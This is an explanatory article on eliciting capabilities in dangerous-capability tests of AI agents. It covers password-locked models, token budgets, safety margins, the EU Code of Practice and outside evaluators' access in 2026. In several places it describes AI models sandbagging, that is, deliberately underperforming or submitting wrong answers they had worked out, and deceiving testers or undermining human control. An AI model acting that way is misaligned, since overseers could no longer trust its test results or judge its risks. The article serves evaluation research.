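The training may also reward the wrong behaviour. Developers often train on human demonstrations, but a model's best strategy may differ from a person's. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as people did, so training them to work like people could make them worse. If human graders score the model's work instead, they may not recognise an answer that is better than their own, or notice that the model is performing below its ability.

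Even a good training signal may not remove the underperformance. If a model underperforms on only a few of many tasks, correcting this barely improves its average result, so training may leave it in place. Some abilities may also be hard to train directly. For example, a model that learned to adapt to new information over several days might be able to do the same over a month, even if no training run lasted that long. In reinforcement learning, a model could avoid its best strategies, and training cannot reward a strategy the model never tries. Developers could reduce this problem by suggesting strategies and checking whether the model carries them out competently.

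Experiments on password-locked models can show whether a method recovers an ability the researchers already know about, but not whether a model has abilities beyond that level. An estimate of a model's upper limit can also become outdated when somebody develops a better scaffold or training method, so Redwood Research recommends repeating the tests as methods improve.

How much it matters whether the training taught the skill depends on the purpose of the test. If criminals could steal a model and give it the same training, its developer needs to know how dangerous it would be afterwards, whether or not it already had the ability. But a researcher studying what macaques understand about mirrors needs to know what they could do before the training.

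## How to design the test and report a low score

Whether a kind of help is fair depends on what the tester wants to conclude, so the tester defines that conclusion first and then chooses tasks to test it.

### Before the first trial

The tester should first write down the skill, the conditions, and the result that would count as lacking the skill. A claim such as "With a command line and 20 million tokens, the agent breaks into fewer than one in ten of these practice servers" is specific enough to turn out wrong, whereas "The agent cannot hack" is too vague to test. The tester should also decide at this stage which of the test's demands are part of the skill.

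A test for a dangerous ability should match the skills and resources of the people who might misuse it. UK AISI distinguishes malicious actors by their skill at elicitation, their knowledge of the subject and the computing power they can get. A model that fails with a beginner's prompts may succeed with an expert's, so a low score with simple prompts is reassuring only about misuse by beginners.

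Next, the tester lists what the subject wants, what it fears and what it normally uses the skill for. Each entry is a possible reason why an able subject might fail, so it points to a version of the test worth trying. For an animal, the list might include its favourite food, its rank in the group and the senses it relies on. For a person, it should include what happens after a low score, such as a disability payment or a lighter sentence. A language model may have no wants or fears, but its training gives it tendencies that can affect its score in the same way. Its list would include the requests it declines, the formats it has seen most often, and anything in the prompt that suggests a high score will have consequences.

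### Controls and pilot tests

A positive control should share everything with the real test except the difficult part. An AI agent's control, for example, should make it open the same kind of file and submit an answer through the same tool, because a question in a chat window would not reveal a broken connection. If the subject fails the control, the tester has to repair the setup before a low score can count as evidence about the skill. With people and animals, the tester should repeat the control at the end, in case they have grown tired. A model starts each run afresh, but the tester should repeat its control whenever someone changes the software around it.

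The tester then pilots several framings and rewards on separate items, to avoid tailoring them to the final test. When METR measured the effect of its own elicitation, it used a mix of new tasks rather than the ones it had used to develop the scaffold. A pilot also shows whether the items are the right difficulty. Schubiger and colleagues point out that a test can be too hard or too easy to detect differences between individuals. If every subject scores near zero, the tester needs easier items.

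### The final protocol

After the pilot, the tester chooses one version and fixes the number of trials, the reward or budget, the scoring, and the rules for excluding trials and ending a session. If the tester adds versions after seeing the results, the report should identify them, because each one gives the subject another chance to pass by luck.

To find out why a score is low, the tester changes one factor at a time. With five factors that have two settings each, this takes six conditions (the baseline and one for each change), while testing every combination would take 2^5, or 32. However, this method can miss changes that help only together. For example, a larger token budget may be useless unless the scaffold also keeps notes. A final condition that combines all the promising changes is therefore worth adding.

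Individuals vary a lot, so differences between two versions of a test are easier to detect if each subject takes both. According to *Principles of Animal Cognition for LLM Evaluations*, such designs sometimes need only two subjects. Animals and people remember the version they took first, so half should start with each version. But a tester can run a model from the same starting point each time, so the order does not matter.

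A test should offer enough options that success by chance is unlikely. Suppose an animal knows where the food is on 60% of trials and guesses on the rest. With two containers, it gets 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 80%, of trials right. If the pass mark is nine out of ten, a pure guesser passes 1.1% of the time, but this animal passes only 38% of the time. With four containers, the animal gets 70% of trials right, but the pass mark can drop to six out of ten because a pure guesser reaches it only 2% of the time. The animal then passes 85% of the time, so a failure over the same number of trials is much better evidence that an animal lacks the ability.

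A large set of items also makes memorising less worthwhile. *Principles of Animal Cognition for LLM Evaluations* describes an experiment in which pigeons had to pick the picture that matched a sample. They memorised the answers when there were only 24 pictures, but used the general rule when there were up to 768.

Several of these steps differ in practice between animals, people and AI systems:

| Step | Animal | Person | AI system |
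|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining the task | Demonstration or training, with a limit on practice | Instructions and a question to check understanding | Instructions that state the scoring, the budget and any forbidden shortcuts |
| Giving a reason to try | Food that the individual likes, in a place where it feels safe | Payment for correct answers, offered to a random half | Clear prompts, and fine-tuning where the tester has access |
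| Repeating the test | Fatigue and memory limit repetition | Practice raises scores | Only the cost of computing limits repetition |
| Preventing undeserved passes | More containers, and an experimenter who does not know the answer | More options, or open questions | New problems whose answers a program can check |
| Recording failures | Video, response times and side preferences | Blank, late and wrong answers, and an interview afterwards | Full transcripts and the number of tokens used |

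### Reading the failures

The tester should sort the failures by type before interpreting the total, because a subject that never responded provides different evidence from one that chose wrongly. METR's distinction between spurious failures, real failures and trade-offs is one way to do this for AI systems. Researchers who test animals also have an ethical reason to record failures in detail. *Principles of Animal Cognition for LLM Evaluations* points out that live-animal experiments are expensive and raise serious moral concerns, so researchers have to design them to be informative even when the animals do something unexpected.

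Some passes deserve the same scrutiny as failures. A tester who looks only for undeserved failures can only raise the score, and may miss passes that came from cheating or leaked answers.

### An example with 100 tasks

Suppose an AI agent attempts 100 programming tasks once each, with a budget of 2 million tokens per task, and passes 40. The testers read the transcripts of the 60 failures. In 12 of them, the agent refused or submitted its answer in the wrong format. In another 18, it reached the token limit. In the remaining 30, it submitted a wrong answer before reaching the limit.

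After the testers reword the instructions and fix the answer format, the agent passes 9 of the 12 tasks and gets the other three wrong. With ten times the budget, 11 of the 18 runs that had reached the limit pass, and the other seven reach the new limit.

| Outcome | First run | After both changes |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | 40 | 60 |
| Refusals and format errors | 12 | 0 |
| Runs that reached the token limit | 18 | 7 |
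| Wrong answers | 30 | 33 |

If e stands for both changes, the demonstrated gap is G(e) = 60 − 40 = 20 points. The report should list the two parts of this gap separately, because they matter to different readers. Someone limited to 2 million tokens per task should expect about 49 passes.

The testers should also rerun the other 70 tasks with the new settings, because rerunning only the failures would give the agent a second chance wherever it had been unlucky, without any risk of losing a pass. In this example the results stay the same. In practice a few would change, and the testers should report the score from the complete rerun.

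The score of 60 is a lower bound, because some of the seven unfinished runs might succeed with more tokens. If all of them did, the score would be 67. Even higher scores might be possible, because the agent had only one attempt at the 33 tasks it got wrong, with one prompt and one scaffold. The lower bound applies only to these 100 tasks. If they are a random sample of a larger set, the agent's success rate on the whole set under the same conditions could plausibly be between 50% and 69%.

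A report of the result could read:

> The agent solved 60 of 100 tasks in one attempt each, with up to 20 million tokens per task. In the first round, with 2 million tokens, it solved 40. Correcting refusals and format errors added 9 solved tasks, and the larger budget added 11. Seven attempts still reached the token limit, and 33 ended in a wrong answer. The testers did not fine-tune the agent or try another scaffold.

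The last sentence is easy to leave out, but it shows the next team where to look for a higher score.

### From a low score to a safety decision

AI developers use tests of dangerous abilities to decide whether to release a model or continue training it. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Declare and Justify* that a low score is reassuring only if several assumptions hold. The developer must have thought of all the relevant ways the model could cause harm. Any model that can do the dangerous task must also be able to do the test tasks. This assumption fails if, for example, a model that cannot break into practice servers can still get into a company's network by tricking an employee. Finally, the testers must have elicited the ability adequately.

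How much elicitation is enough depends on the danger. If the concern is misuse, testers have to get at least as much out of the model as criminals could. Being able to fine-tune the model helps them do this when the public can reach it only through a monitored service. When the concern is that the model could cause harm by itself, there is no human attacker to match, so testers have to get close to the limit of what the model can do. Barnett and Thiergart think it is unclear how anyone could currently justify claiming to have done this.

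They want regulators to require a published list of such assumptions, with a justification for each, and a review by outside experts. They also want development of a high-risk system to stop if the justifications are inadequate. Given their view of autonomous abilities, this rule might halt much of the work on advanced models, which many governments and companies would not accept. The list is useful even without the rule, because critics can use it to see which claim to attack.

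A safety margin allows for what the test missed and for what will change before the next one. One simple rule is to treat the model as having the ability if

S(e) + u + r × t ≥ T

where T is the score at which the developer would add safeguards, u is the number of points that unfinished runs could add, r is the expected gain per month from better tools and methods, and t is the number of months until the next test. In the example, u is 7. With an invented gain of 1.5 points per month and six months to the next test, the total is 60 + 7 + 9 = 76. If T is 75, the developer should add the safeguards now, although the measured score is 15 points below the threshold.

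The expected gain is the hardest number to estimate. UK AISI suggests that elicitation experiments may help with forecasting, because what a model can do with a lot of help today may indicate what later models will do. A second team can provide such evidence by trying to beat the score. It should choose its own prompts and scaffold, since a team that copies the first one's methods will probably miss the same things, and it should confirm any higher score on new tasks. If a capable team with enough time and access makes no progress, the low score becomes more credible. Adding a margin to the score does not correct for testing the wrong skill.

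### What the EU Code of Practice requires

The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI), published in 2025, turns some of this advice into commitments. The Code is voluntary, but following it is one way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers only the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The Act's rules for these models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026, according to the institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

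Companies that sign the safety chapter agree to use "at least state-of-the-art" elicitation. They have to reduce the risk that they underestimate a model or that it deceives its testers, for example by sandbagging. At a minimum, they have to match the elicitation skills of people who might misuse the model, and the tools and scaffolds customers will use with it.

Under the Code, testers should also get enough computing power for long runs and reruns, and engineering support to fix software bugs and refusals that lower the score. They should have access to the version of the model with the fewest safety restrictions, if one exists. The Code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most tests. That is close to METR's estimate that a small, experienced team could follow its elicitation guidelines within a month.

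These requirements are more specific about misuse than about a model that acts by itself. A tester can ask what a criminal group could achieve and try to match it, but the duty to match misusers sets no comparable standard for autonomous abilities, which worried Barnett and Thiergart. The Code also requires a safety margin that accounts for under-elicitation and later improvements, but lets the developer choose its size.

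Before releasing a model in the EU, the developer sends a report to the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for AI. The report must describe how the testers elicited the model's abilities and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, though the AI Office can ask for more. In the 100-task example, five transcripts chosen at random from the first run would have a 52% chance of including none of the 12 refusals and format errors.

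Developers generally have to update the report for their most capable models at least every six months, and sooner if new tools, further training or more computing power undermine the case that the risk is acceptable. The public may see only a summary, so outside readers often cannot check the elicitation.

### What developers promise and report

The safety plans that Barnett and Thiergart describe, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, share a basic structure in which the company tests for a dangerous ability or an early sign of one, and takes precautions or stops if the model shows it. METR (2025) hosts a framework text, partly derived from the EU Code, that requires state-of-the-art elicitation, tests at set points during development and appropriate safety margins. Such wording commits a company to making an effort, but readers can't tell from it how many tokens a model had or whether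 anyone fine-tuned it.

Reports on individual models contain more detail. In *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the Future of Life Institute compared what eight developers reported with the requirements of the Code. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, it noted flexible token limits in cybersecurity tests and results based on five attempts in some tests related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. These details let readers judge how hard the testers tried.

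### The access that outside evaluators gained in 2026

Outside evaluators can check such reports only if they have access to the right versions of a model. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research argued that testing the final version shortly before release is not enough, because some of the most serious risks may arise while a company is still using the model internally.

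Access had already improved early in the year. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models and the raw reasoning those models write before they answer. This reasoning may show that a model worked out the right answer and then submitted a wrong one.

In the second half of the year, companies began to let evaluators work inside their offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team of six from METR had access similar to an employee's, including company laptops and internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. It can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, but METR may say whether it considers those redactions justified.

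Redactions can still hide much of the evidence behind an assessment. METR also assessed how quickly Anthropic's models are improving, with staff who worked at the company from August to October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR said Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement for much of the argument.

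OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first embedded assessors. Under one agreement, described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce's staff can examine a handful of models and their raw reasoning for six weeks from early December, including at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. They are not allowed to publish results about internal models, and OpenAI decides on requests for more access. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI declined and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

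Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), but noted that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. NPR made the same comparison in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six people from Apollo to spend four months inside OpenAI, investigating whether its models try to undermine human control. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that OpenAI had narrowed the access, and that Apollo might therefore be unable to reach a definitive finding. If so, a report that found no such behaviour would be weak evidence that the models are safe. Apollo's agreement does at least allow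 it to describe the limits of its work publicly.

The Apollo and Transluce projects examine whether models behave as intended, rather than what they can do. Access to raw reasoning should help answer both questions. A capability test may also require fine-tuning, which Transluce's published terms do not mention.

### Costs and comparability

Most of the expense is staff time. At the prices AISI paid in its tests, running all 100 tasks in the example with the larger budget would cost less than $1,000, but somebody has to read the transcripts and fix the problems. METR describes its procedure as labour-intensive. Permanent outside evaluation costs far more. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years, though that money also pays for work other than capability tests.

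More elicitation is worth doing only if it could change a decision. A developer that will add the safeguards anyway can assume the model has the ability and skip further testing. A researcher who has to keep monkeys hungry or separate them from their group should set a stricter limit on testing, because each further version of a test prolongs the stress. If the answer is unlikely to change a conclusion that matters, the researcher should stop and report that the question remains open.

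Scores from tests designed for each subject are also harder to compare. Suppose a second agent scores 50 on the original version of the 100-task test and 55 after similar improvements. It beats the first agent 50 to 40 on the original version but loses 60 to 55 after elicitation. The original scores show which agent does better without special preparation, and the later scores show which can do more with it. The second comparison is fair only if the testers made a similar effort for both agents. If they spent three weeks on one and an afternoon on the other, the ranking partly reflects that difference in effort.

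A report should give the score on a standard version of the test, the score after elicitation, and the staff time and computing power used. If the standard version stays the same for years, it can also show trends, even after better versions exist.

For animals, a standard test may not be fair to any species, since using identical equipment does not remove the contextual variables that Macphail described. One partial solution, which Thomas proposed, is to vary only the difficulty and compare how each species' score changes. In a memory test, clumsiness with the apparatus lowers scores at every delay, whereas a weak memory should lower them most after long delays.

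Comparability also has legal consequences for AI developers. Under the EU Code, a developer can skip outside evaluation of a model if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the full process. One condition is that it scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences. A more capable model could meet that condition if testers elicited it less thoroughly than the old one. The Code reduces this risk by applying its elicitation standard to these benchmarks too and by requiring a safety margin for measurement errors. A regulator checking the comparison needs to know how much elicitation each model received.
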